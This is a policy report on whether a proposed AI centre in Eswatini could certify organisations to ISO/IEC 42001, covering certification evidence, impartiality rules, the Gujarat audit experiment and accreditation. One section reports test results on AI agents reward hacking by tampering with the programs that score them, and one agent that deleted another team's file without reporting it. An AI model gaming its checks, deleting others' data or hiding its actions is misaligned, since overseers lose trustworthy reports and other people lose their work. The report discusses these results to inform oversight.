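The best-known study of this kind on ISO 9001 is *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), which used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Levine and Toffel used each company's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard (its propensity score). They then compared adopters with non-adopters that had seemed about as likely to adopt. They had plenty of non-adopters to choose from, because there were only about six adoptions for every 1,000 yearly company records.

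The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters also grew faster in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings.

Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. An owner who expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for an ISO 9001 audit, so part of the difference in survival may come from plans that no database contains. This is less of a problem for the growth figures. More of the non-adopters failed, so the survivors were probably the stronger ones, which should make the adopters' advantage in growth look smaller than it was.

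The study is decent evidence that ISO 9001 is more than paperwork, or at least that adopting it does not ruin companies. It supports the view, common in standards work, that customers reward good procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure, so it might bring similar commercial benefits, but a lender can increase its sales while still refusing loans to farmers who should get them.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

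ISO 14001 is a closer comparison, because pollution, like a bad automated decision, mostly harms people outside the organisation. The two standards also work in much the same way. A factory with an ISO 14001 certificate sets its own environmental objectives, monitors its progress and corrects failures, but the standard does not limit its emissions.

Most published studies of ISO 14001 report favourable results, but many use similar methods and concentrate on a few countries that do not represent certificate holders worldwide. This makes them a weak guide to what would happen in Eswatini.

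Some of the less favourable studies are more informative. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, cites Barla (2007), King and colleagues (2005), and Nawrocka and Parker (2009) as evidence that certification does not always improve environmental performance. Barla compared water pollution from the same Quebec pulp and paper mills before and after certification. This controls for any lasting difference between well-run and badly run mills, but not for other changes a mill made at the same time, such as buying new equipment.

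#### Certificates without compliance

Aravind and Christmann (2011) explained the mixed results by arguing that some firms want a certificate to look respectable, and do too little of what the standard requires to get its benefits. When they compared industrial sites, they found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified sites overall, but certified sites that had implemented the standard properly did better than uncertified ones. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) restatement of the study, certified firms that had not invested much time or money in maintaining their environmental systems performed no differently from firms without a certificate.

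This partly separates the effect of the certificate from the effect of the work behind it. If the certificate alone made the difference, both kinds of certified site should have done better. But it does not fully rule out the possibility that the sites that did better were simply better run. A site that follows its environmental procedures carefully probably also maintains its boilers, and might have polluted less without any standard.

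Managers therefore choose how to adopt a standard as well as whether to adopt it. Ferron Vilchez starts from the premise that they can adopt it symbolically. The Greek study links the choice to outside pressure, and suggests that more pressure does not always lead to more genuine use of the standard. If investors or foreign customers insist on a certificate, a lender may improve its management or may only obtain the certificate.

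Tesseract Academy recommends that buyers ask for the certificate number, the date the certification body gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, and the list of controls the holder excluded. The answers would show whether the certificate is dubious or its scope is narrow, but not whether staff routinely follow the procedures.

### What carries over to AI

The gap between certificates and practice will very probably appear in AI too. ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations set their own limits, and auditors see only a sample of records on visits announced in advance. Three features of AI also make the older evidence a less reliable guide.

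**AI models change quickly.** Gray Swan, an American start-up that tests them, lists three new Google models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A paper mill, by contrast, may run the same machinery for decades, so an auditor who returns after a year finds much the same plant. A certified organisation is supposed to reassess its risks before it switches to a new AI model, but the auditors might not check this until many months later.

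AI suppliers are often abroad. A mill controls its own waste pipe, but a bank in Mbabane cannot repair the American model it uses, and is too small a customer to demand the developer's test records. The bank can still decide which tasks to give the model, check the results, and change supplier. Certification may improve those decisions, but the ISO 14001 studies offer little evidence about firms that depend so heavily on someone else's product.

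**Harm can be hard to measure.** Instruments can measure what a mill discharges, and many governments require factories to report it, which is how researchers got their data. There is no such record when a lender wrongly refuses a loan to a creditworthy farmer. This makes it easier for a lender to hold a certificate without improving anything. But certification could also achieve more in AI than it did for pollution, because a lender that has to monitor its model may start counting wrongful refusals for the first time.

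### What direct tests can find

In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

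In one of the failures Faisal described, an agent had the job of freeing up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A company that gave an agent access to its customer records would want to know how often the agent does this sort of thing.

An audit of the developer's management system is not designed to measure such behaviour. OpenAI and Google Cloud both appear on Bologa's list of certificate holders, yet OpenAI made the model with the lowest cheating rate and Google the one with the highest. Google Cloud's certificate may not cover the team that developed Gemini 3.8 Flash, so this does not prove that the certificate is worthless.

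Two newer Google models, which Gray Swan dates six days apart, are a fairer comparison. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Google presumably developed both under much the same policies, but a buyer who chose Hydrogen would get a model that cheated more than twice as often.

Direct tests have their own weaknesses. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so it is harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are realistic. Its test covers agents doing ordinary tasks, so it would not help anyone judge a credit model. But the behaviour also appears outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's own tests of what models can do.

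### Acting on a test result

Defenders of certification can reply that a test result is useless to an organisation that is not ready to act on it. Suppose a bank in Mbabane learns that the agent it uses to update customer accounts cheats in 18.6 per cent of test runs. The bank needs someone to receive this news who has the authority to switch the agent off, a list of the places where it uses the agent, and records good enough to find the accounts the agent may have damaged. If it has none of these, it may go on using the agent for months. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have roles, records and incident handling.

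*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) similarly recommends building red-teaming into an organisation's management system, with set procedures, regular reviews and corrective action. The tests can then continue when staff leave or the organisation changes supplier. At the invented lender in Mbabane, nobody took over the monthly counts after the analyst resigned.

Someone must be responsible for acting on a result, as the defenders say, but a bank can assign responsibilities and keep records without paying for a certificate. Certification adds a yearly visit from an outsider, who may notice when the work has stopped. Aravind and Christmann's weak implementers were also certified, so these visits do not always prevent weak implementation, and they may be less effective because clients pay their auditors.

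Test results could make the visits more useful, because auditors usually have to rely on records that the organisation chose to keep. If the proposed laboratory in Mbabane had already found that a lender's model wrongly refuses many farmers, the auditors could ask questions that are much harder to answer with a well-written policy: when the lender learned of this, who decided what to do, and whether the error rate fell afterwards.

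## Can the centre advise businesses and also certify them?

The partners plan to help businesses and public institutions adopt AI, and may later offer certificates as well. This could create a conflict of interest, because an auditor who helped a lender write its AI policy last year is badly placed to find fault with it this year. Under international rules, the Authority, as a certification body, may not advise anyone on setting up a management system. If AICE Africa has given a client that advice, the client should normally wait two years before the Authority certifies it.

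Some of the partners have more than one role. The Authority both promotes standards and certifies firms that follow them. SADCAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists N. K. Mhlanga, presumably the executive director, as management signatory of the certification service, so one person seems to represent both the certifiers and the partnership. AICE Africa, the centre's technical partner, also sells AI services. Its chief executive, John Kamara, holds a post at Equity Group Holdings, a banking group that might one day want a certificate. These overlaps are not evidence that anyone has acted improperly.

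### What the rules allow

SADCAS accredited the Authority's quality management certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the standard's rules on impartiality already apply to that work. The rules cover threats that arise when an auditor wants to keep a client's fee (self-interest), judges work that colleagues did (self-review), trusts a client too much after years of visits (familiarity) or fears a powerful client (intimidation). A certification body must identify such threats and judge how serious they are. It must avoid some altogether and control the rest.

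ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 bans certification bodies from providing management system consultancy. It defines this as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system, for example by writing a client's procedures or giving the client specific solutions. *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, guidance from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes the ban. The ban also applies to every other part of the same legal entity and any entity the certification body controls.

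The ban extends to standards that the body does not certify against. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, cites a European ruling that a body accredited for quality and environmental certification could not advise a client on workplace safety, because the clause is meant to keep certification bodies out of management system consultancy entirely. ACCREDIA's guidance binds only the bodies it accredits, but SADCAS applies the same standard. If SADCAS reads the clause the same way, the Authority cannot help a bank build an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, even while it offers no AI certification.

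Some help with AI, such as showing a clinic how to install a chatbot, is not in itself management system consultancy. ACCREDIA allows a certification body to sell services near the boundary, such as preparing a client's risk analysis, but not to organisations it certifies in the same field, nor to applicants until two years have passed. It is less strict about technical measurements and gap analyses that propose no specific solution. The centre's future laboratory could therefore probably measure a bank's error rates without disqualifying the Authority, as long as it did not tell the bank how to reduce them.

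A different clause applies to a consultant that is separate from the certification body but has a relationship with it. Advice from such a consultant is a "significant threat to impartiality", and the recognised remedy is for the certification body to wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying the client. IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, describes the same waiting period for a certification body that has carried out a client's internal audits.

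Calling an assessment an inspection would not avoid these problems. Inspection bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17020. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, the March 2026 edition strengthens the standard's requirements on impartiality and independence.

### AICE Africa advises a bank

Suppose AICE Africa finishes writing a bank's AI policy and risk procedures in March 2029, and the bank then applies to the Authority for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Whether the Authority may certify the bank depends on the centre's legal form, which the partners have not disclosed. If the centre is a department of the Authority and AICE Africa's staff worked in its name, the Authority has in effect provided the consultancy itself, which is a breach that waiting would not undo. If AICE Africa acted as a separate company outside the Authority's control, the two-year gap applies, and the Authority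 could certify the bank from March 2031.

The bank does not have to wait two years for a certificate, because it could go to an accredited certification body that has no link with AICE Africa. For AICE Africa itself, the two-year gap starts only when its advice ends, so the gap will not start while it updates the procedures every year under a maintenance contract.

The case is less clear if AICE Africa only built the bank's credit model. That is a technical service, but the auditors would have to examine how well the bank controls a product that their partner sold, and AICE Africa may have taught those auditors what to look for. A two-year gap would be sensible here too, even if SADCAS did not require it.

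The rules on individuals are stricter. ACCREDIA does not let employees audit a client, or decide on its certificate, while also working for that client. Kamara's post would matter if a company in the Equity group applied and Kamara had any part in the audit or decision. Equity is based in Kenya, so this may never happen, though the partners hope to work across the region. Kamara could step aside, but the Authority would still have to consider whether its auditors felt free to fail a company connected with their partner's chief executive.

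### The centre trains the bank's staff

Training is the easiest case, because the standard does not count general training as consultancy. A trainer may explain what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, describe common methods and work through a fictional lender's mistakes, but may not rewrite the bank's own draft risk procedure with the class. A useful test is whether the course would make sense to a rival bank without changes.

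ACCREDIA allows a course for a single company's staff, but it wants the certification body to examine the risk of excessive familiarity and to take extra care if the trainer is also an auditor. The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the trainer do the bank's first audit. If trainees audited the bank's real AI records as an exercise, this could amount to an internal audit, which would start the two-year gap.

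On ACCREDIA's reading, the rules allow training and certification to be offered together, but not consultancy and certification to be advertised together. This could be awkward for a centre that offers adoption support and certificates under one name. If the services go ahead, the partners should sell them separately, and nobody should suggest that buying one makes the other easier to get.

### The centre assesses EswasaOne

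The centre could not independently certify EswasaOne, the Authority's own AI platform. The Authority owns the processes that the platform is meant to run, AICE Africa is responsible for the technical work, and the centre belongs to both. An assessment by any of them would be a self-assessment, however competent the assessors were.

The assessment would still be worth doing, because the staff could practise on a system they know well and might find faults before a manufacturer relied on a wrong answer. The partners would only have to call the result a self-assessment and, ideally, ask an outside laboratory or university to repeat part of the work.

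EswasaOne also raises a confidentiality concern. It is meant to handle certification and inspection, so it may hold audit findings about companies. If AICE Africa maintains the software and also advises businesses, its consultants could learn about the weaknesses of a client's competitors. The Authority would need to control who can read those findings and record who has read them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

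The ban on consultancy does not remove the more common conflict of interest that arises because the client chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested the effect of changing this arrangement, conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

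Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit that would have cost many auditors around 40,000 rupees to do properly. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

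The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report found.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
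- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

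| Readings late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the change was not due to more honest firms joining the new system. But the dust readings show that some false reporting continued under the new system.

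The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent for air and water pollutants together. In the original results, nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement and many of them remained above the limits.

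Those plants were the most likely to face severe action from the regulator. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution because they went to a regulator known to act on serious violations.

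Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the study had no separate comparison group for the bonus. They also warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

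### What the centre could copy

The Authority could adopt some of these features without any new law. It could fix the fee before an audit begins, choose the auditors itself, and pay for random re-checks. It could also reward accuracy, though this would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second laboratory could measure the same chimney and compare numbers. Competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a bank's risk assessment is good enough, so re-checks would work best on facts, such as whether the monthly error counts exist and whether the laboratory gets the same figures.

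Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy in Eswatini because ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. A plant in Gujarat had to accept the auditor it was given, but a bank in Mbabane that expected a strict audit from the Authority could buy its certificate from a foreign body or go without one. Only a regulator with power over the bank could require the audit, prevent the bank from choosing a lenient certifier, and act on a bad report.

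Gujarat's later experience confirms that audit reform depends heavily on the authorities. In 2015 the regulator adopted the reform, under which software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the study, attributes the adoption partly to the court's supervision, the regulator's early involvement, and wide agreement that the old audits did not work. None of these conditions yet exists for AI audits in Eswatini.

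India has since extended part of the idea nationwide. Rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to review their own work, but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant and that the boards' power to punish violations was unclear.

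### Too few experts for separate roles

Defenders of the centre can reply that these rules suit large countries. Eswatini may have only a handful of people who understand both AI and auditing, and if those who certify can never advise, many businesses may get no help. Relying on foreigners is expensive. Tsabedze reported in *SWASA to Issue ISO 9001 Standard Certification* that before the Authority offered quality management certificates, local firms had to hire consultants and get certified from outside the country.

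The reply has some merit, but large countries have a version of the same problem. A query to European Accreditation describes certification bodies whose outside auditors often run one-person consultancies. Under a 2019 clarification that ACCREDIA reproduces, a certification body may use a consultancy's employees as auditors if it assigns each audit itself and has ruled out any conflict of interest. So an AICE Africa engineer could help the Authority audit a sugar company that AICE Africa had never advised. Eswatini doesn't need a separate expert for every role if it keeps each client's advisers and auditors separate.

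Even this could be difficult if AICE Africa came to advise most of the large banks. Several safeguards would help, and the partners could adopt most of them before the first certificate is issued.

A separate company for advice would help only if the Authority did not control it, because the ban on consultancy also applies to companies the Authority controls. A university or AICE Africa could run the advisory service under its own name. Advice and certification would also need separate finances. ACCREDIA does not normally allow a consultancy to finance a certification body, and if AICE Africa received a share of certificate fees, it would gain from certificates being easy to get.

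An outside reviewer from another country's standards body could make the final decision on a certificate. SABS, South Africa's standards body, states in its *Process and Procedure* that it keeps certification decisions independent of commercial and operational interests, so its staff should know how to do this. A committee of bank customers, businesses and public officials could also review how the Authority handles conflicts of interest, provided its members see the awkward cases.

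Publishing conflicts of interest would cost almost nothing. The Authority could list every organisation that AICE Africa has advised, the date the advice ended, and the outside posts of everyone involved in audits. A farmer or journalist could then check whether two years had passed since the advice ended. But disclosure does not remove a conflict, and it works only if somebody reads the list.

Pooling fees would make auditors less financially dependent on the particular clients they audit. Clients would pay a fixed amount into a fund managed by an outside body, and the fund would pay for the audits regardless of their findings. But while certification is voluntary, the fund would still lose money whenever a dissatisfied client left.

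**Random re-checks** need to cover a larger share of audits in a small country. Suppose the Authority audits ten organisations a year and its auditors are too lenient with three of them. If outsiders re-check two of the ten at random, they have a 47 per cent chance of missing all three. If they re-check five, the chance falls to 8 per cent. Five re-checks a year might be affordable, especially if a partner abroad did them in exchange for similar work by the Authority.

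## What the Authority can certify now and what it would need

The Authority has no AI audits to re-check yet. It is accredited for one standard, ISO 9001, in five sectors. To offer accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, it would need people experienced in both AI and auditing, a first client, and an accreditation body prepared to assess the work. It could probably get all of these, but not before about 2029.

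### The accreditation it holds

The Authority first gained accreditation on 2 September 2022, under a partnership between SADCAS and SANAS, South Africa's accreditation body. The schedule dated 25 November 2025, apparently the latest, covers quality management in food, drink and tobacco; chemicals; pharmaceuticals; basic metals; and health and social work. The accreditation expires on 1 September 2027, so SADCAS will probably be reassessing the Authority around the time of the Mbabane summit in July.

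The Authority's accreditation does not cover information technology, finance or public administration, which are separate sectors in this system. It could give an accredited quality certificate to a clinic that uses a chatbot, but not to the company that wrote the chatbot or to a bank. Adding these sectors to its ISO 9001 work would be a sensible early step, because its auditors would get to know software firms and lenders while using a standard they already understand.

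Announcing the accreditation in 2022, the commerce minister, Manqoba Khumalo, said, "We pray that this will continue to other programmes," according to Tsabedze. Three years later, the accreditation schedule still listed only ISO 9001. Environmental management and food safety would have been easier to add than AI, since SADCAS already accredits certifiers for both.

The Authority has still done better than some of its neighbours. Botswana's standards bureau began seeking the same accreditation in 2015 and received it in March 2025 (SADCAS, 2025). Since accreditation for a well-known standard can take ten years, accreditation for a new one in a technical field may also be slow.

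### Ingelo and the missing laboratories

Ingelo, a local certification scheme for small businesses, shows how the Authority handles something new. Shops in Eswatini are wary of stocking jam or peanut butter from very small producers because they cannot be sure it is safe. The Authority developed the scheme with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and several public bodies, and the government launched it in November 2024. The Authority wrote a "cottage standard" for small production sites, and 20 firms joined the first round. In *Government Launches Local Certification Scheme* (2024), UNDP expected these firms to receive certificates for products such as biscuits, coffee and floor polish between late 2025 and early 2026, at least a year after the launch.

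Testing made certification expensive because Eswatini had no accredited laboratories for these products and the Authority relied on laboratories in neighbouring countries. Certifying a single product could cost 15,000 emalangeni (about $818), which many small firms could not afford.

In June 2026, SADCAS presented an accreditation certificate to the municipal laboratory in Manzini, which became the country's first accredited food testing laboratory. SADCAS's *The Pioneer* (2026) describes this as an extension, so the laboratory already had accreditation for other work. The extension covers specified microbiological tests on specified materials, and SADCAS's representative, Varsha Gungoa, said at the ceremony that it was "not a blanket accreditation".

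The centre could learn two things from this. First, if a certification scheme starts before there is a local laboratory, its clients have to pay for testing abroad, although an AI model is easier to send abroad than a physical product. Second, a laboratory can begin with a short list of tests and add to it later.

Ingelo is also meant to support firms that are not yet ready for export standards. The Authority could offer small businesses a similar starter scheme for AI, with a few basic requirements and no claim to international recognition, as long as nobody confused it with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

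### Finding the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management, sets minimum experience for each auditor. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the requirements. An auditor needs:

- education to university level or the equivalent
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work on AI systems
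- at least 24 hours of training that includes AI management audits
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, in the past five years.

Training is easy to find, since BSI, the British standards body, already sells courses on auditing AI management (BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Training Courses*). The required work experience is harder to get. An auditor who has spent a career in food factories has plenty of audit days but probably not four years in information technology. An AICE Africa engineer probably has the four years but not the ten supervised audit days, which could be completed in a few months. The fastest way to get AI auditors is therefore to teach engineers to audit. The partners' plan to train existing standards officers is still useful, but it will not by itself produce people who meet the rule.

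The same criteria apply to people who review audit reports or handle appeals. Since nobody should review their own audit or hear an appeal against it, the Authority would probably need at least three qualified people before it could certify anyone. An official with more general knowledge may sign the final decision if someone else has reviewed the report.

#### A concession that ends in 2027

An audit team leader needs more experience, gained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Such people are scarce in southern Africa. For a transition period, however, a future leader can count three information security management audits (ISO/IEC 27001) instead of three AI audits under NABCB's text. The period lasts up to two years after the year of publication, 2025, so it seems to end in December 2027.

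The Authority has no accreditation for information security, but two other African standards bodies do. SADCAS recently accredited the Standards Association of Zimbabwe, its first certifier in that field. Kenya's accreditation service has also accredited the Kenya Bureau of Standards, according to KENAS's *Empowering Quality, Trade, and Digital Security*. If either body let someone from Mbabane join three of its audits during 2027, the Authority could have a team leader without waiting for AI audits to become common in the region. From 2028, the Authority would have to persuade an established AI certifier to provide the training, even though the two would later compete.

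#### What the Authority cannot hand over

ISO/IEC 42006 does not allow a certification body to outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The Authority therefore could not have AICE Africa or BSI run the audits in its name, even though the Standards and Quality Act lets it use outside bodies for its functions. It may still hire individual outside auditors.

The AI rules are also stricter about training than the general ones. They treat public courses with generic material as free of conflict, but exclude courses for one organisation's own staff. If the centre wants to train a bank's employees and later certify the bank, it should train them in a course open to the public.

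### Finding an accreditation body

Neither SADCAS nor SANAS appears to have a programme for AI management. SADCAS's *Accreditation Schemes* lists four kinds of management system for which its accreditation is internationally recognised: quality, environmental, occupational health and safety, and food safety. An article in SADCAS's July 2026 newsletter describes ISO/IEC 42001 and argues that African accreditation bodies must first build up their own knowledge of AI, but it does not announce a programme.

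The Authority could apply anyway. Under SADCAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Management Systems/Product/Persons Certification Bodies* (2025), staff review any request for a field not on the existing list and may ask an advisory committee for a recommendation. SADCAS then checks whether it can carry out the assessment within a year of the application. The applicant has up to six months to correct faults in its documents and may have to start again if it takes longer.

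SADCAS also checks that an applicant has performed at least one certification. The Authority's first AI client would therefore have to accept an unaccredited certificate, which a foreign investor might refuse. A public body or a local company that mainly wanted the practice would be a better first client. Another clause bars an accredited body from certifying outside the listed classifications without SADCAS's written permission. This may apply only to certificates issued under SADCAS's accreditation, but the Authority would be wise to ask before signing that client.

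SADCAS's assessors would also watch the Authority's auditors conduct audits, and the assessors would need to know enough about AI to recognise a poor one. If a certification body has good reason to object to a proposed assessor and no other is available locally, SADCAS can use one from an accreditation body outside the region. The certification body then pays the full cost, including travel. AI specialists may be so hard to find that the Authority should budget for assessors from outside the region even if it has no objection to the one proposed.

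Even then, the accreditation would not gain automatic recognition abroad until SADCAS's peers accepted its work on AI management.

#### How Canada started

An accreditation body can learn along with its first applicants. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada began a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. One part of the pilot assessed an organisation's AI management, and the other examined AI products and services. The council used the results to train its assessors, and accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft.

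The pilot showed that auditors needed to look closely at lists of the AI in use, the origins of data, and models supplied by other companies. The council also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is too general to use alone where the risks are high, and should be paired with sector-specific rules that add testable criteria, as in food safety. Sartoretto works for the council but is unusually frank about the standard's limits. In Eswatini, the Authority could pair a lender's certificate with a laboratory test of how often the lender's model wrongly refuses loans to farmers.

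SADCAS could run a smaller pilot with the Authority as its first applicant. This would suit both, though SADCAS would have to be as willing to reject the Authority's application as any later one.

#### Accreditation from abroad

The Authority could also apply to an accreditation body outside the region. The Standards Organisation of Nigeria got its accreditation from IAS in the United States. IAS (2024) lists four standards, for quality, environmental, safety and food safety management, and the quality scope includes information technology, finance and public administration. SABS, South Africa's standards body, has accreditation from both RvA in the Netherlands and SANAS, according to its *Certification & Audit*.

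RvA already accredits AI certification, as do the British and American bodies UKAS and ANAB. BSI (2026) announced in March that it holds accreditation from all three. UKAS has finished its pilot and is taking applications. These bodies have assessors who know AI certification, but their visits would be expensive, and a centre founded to reduce Africa's reliance on external institutions would depend on one for its standing.

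Few certifiers anywhere have been accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

No African national standards body appears to offer accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification yet, so the Authority could be the first. It would compete with BSI, which has been promoting its accredited service in South Africa since at least November 2025 (ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025)). A company in Mbabane that needs a certificate soon would do better to contact BSI in Johannesburg.

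#### An optimistic timetable

Suppose the Authority hires experienced engineers in early 2027, sends them on audits in Zimbabwe or Kenya that year, certifies its first AI client by mid-2028 and applies to SADCAS at once. If SADCAS takes a year, it would accredit the Authority in mid-2029. A client that was ready sooner could bring that date forward by some months, but one resignation among three qualified people could easily delay it by longer.

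### Being certified before certifying others

Saudi Arabia's standards body, SASO, instead obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from BSI in March 2026 for its own management of AI, which it uses to help validate data in its laboratories, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026). The certificate does not qualify SASO to certify other organizations.

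The Authority could do the same with EswasaOne, the AI platform it is developing. It would need no accreditation, and its staff would have to write an impact assessment and defend it to an outside auditor, which would help prepare them to judge other organisations' assessments. However, a certification body may not certify another certification body's certification activities, so the auditors might have to leave out the part of EswasaOne that handles certification, which could do the most damage if it went wrong.

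Ireland's NSAI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification to other organisations, which is closest to what the partners in Mbabane have in mind. It tells clients that the standard fits with systems they may already have for quality or information security. This would be a good selling point in Eswatini too, if more firms had such systems. Singapore opened a programme to accredit certifiers, which Eswatini relies on SADCAS to do.

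| Body | What it did | Nearest equivalent in Eswatini |
|---|---|---|
| SASO, Saudi Arabia | Had its own management of AI certified | An outside body certifies the Authority's management of EswasaOne |
| NSAI, Ireland | Sells certification to organisations | The Authority certifies banks, clinics and ministries |
| Singapore Accreditation Council | Accredits certifiers | SADCAS opens a programme |
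| Standards Council of Canada | Ran a pilot, then accredited its first certifier | SADCAS runs a pilot with the Authority |

The Authority could complete only the first row before the summit in July 2027, and even that would be quick for a platform still in development.

### What the laboratory would need

The proposed laboratory would be easier to accredit than the certification service, because SADCAS's scheme for testing laboratories is already internationally recognised. SADCAS would still need an assessor who could judge an AI test. The laboratory could copy Manzini and apply for a narrow scope, such as testing chatbots on health questions in siSwati.

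The Authority's harder problems are practical. It would need an engineer to run the tests, an analyst who understands statistics, and siSwati speakers to write prompts and grade answers. The siSwati speakers could work part-time, but banks and foreign companies pay well for the skills the engineer and analyst would have.

Computing power should not be a serious obstacle at first. The laboratory can test small models on an ordinary computer and use large commercial models over the internet for a fee. It would have to rent servers to run the largest downloadable models. UNDP's *Unveiling Eswatini's Digital Path* (2024), a summary of the agency's digital readiness assessment, found that internet connections were expensive and infrastructure was limited, so even remote testing may cost more in Mbabane than in Cape Town.

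Access to models may be more difficult. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but a lender's credit model runs on the lender's or its supplier's computers. Certification auditors have some power to get access, because they must ask in advance whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and the audit cannot go ahead if it would be inadequate without that material. A laboratory that depends on a supplier's goodwill has no such power. The government could provide it by requiring suppliers to allow independent tests in every contract for AI that it buys.

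The laboratory would also need realistic data. To check a credit model, it would need to know which borrowers repaid, and testing a medical model may require patients' notes. Such records are highly sensitive. The European Union and the German development agency GIZ are helping Eswatini write data protection guidelines for finance and health, according to EEAS's *EU proud to support Eswatini in developing national data policy* (2026). These guidelines could help the centre more than a new computer would if they set out how a laboratory may use such records and how it must remove names and delete the files afterwards.

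Steady funding is the largest need, because a test result goes out of date when the model changes. Fees are unlikely to cover the cost. Suppose that the laboratory costs 3 million emalangeni a year, an invented figure, and charges 15,000 per test, the upper price that UNDP gave for certifying one of Ingelo's products. It would have to sell:

3,000,000 ÷ 15,000 = 200 tests a year

That is nearly four a week in a very small country. A realistic AI test would cost more than this, but a higher price would drive away small firms. The laboratory will probably need public money or grants, as the AI safety hub in Cape Town does. A grant for salaries would be more useful than one for equipment, but harder to win.

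### Who would want a certificate?

Worldwide demand for these certificates is still small. Even if there were 500, distributed evenly by population, Eswatini would have less than a tenth of one. The number is likely to grow, but the Authority would need customers from other countries, or a government that required certificates, to keep three AI auditors busy.

Private demand in Eswatini would come mainly from banks, insurers and mobile phone companies with foreign investors or partners. Some belong to regional groups that may prefer to buy one certificate for the whole group. UNDP's assessment described the digital economy as in its early stages, with too few technology providers and little finance, so there are few local AI developers to certify.

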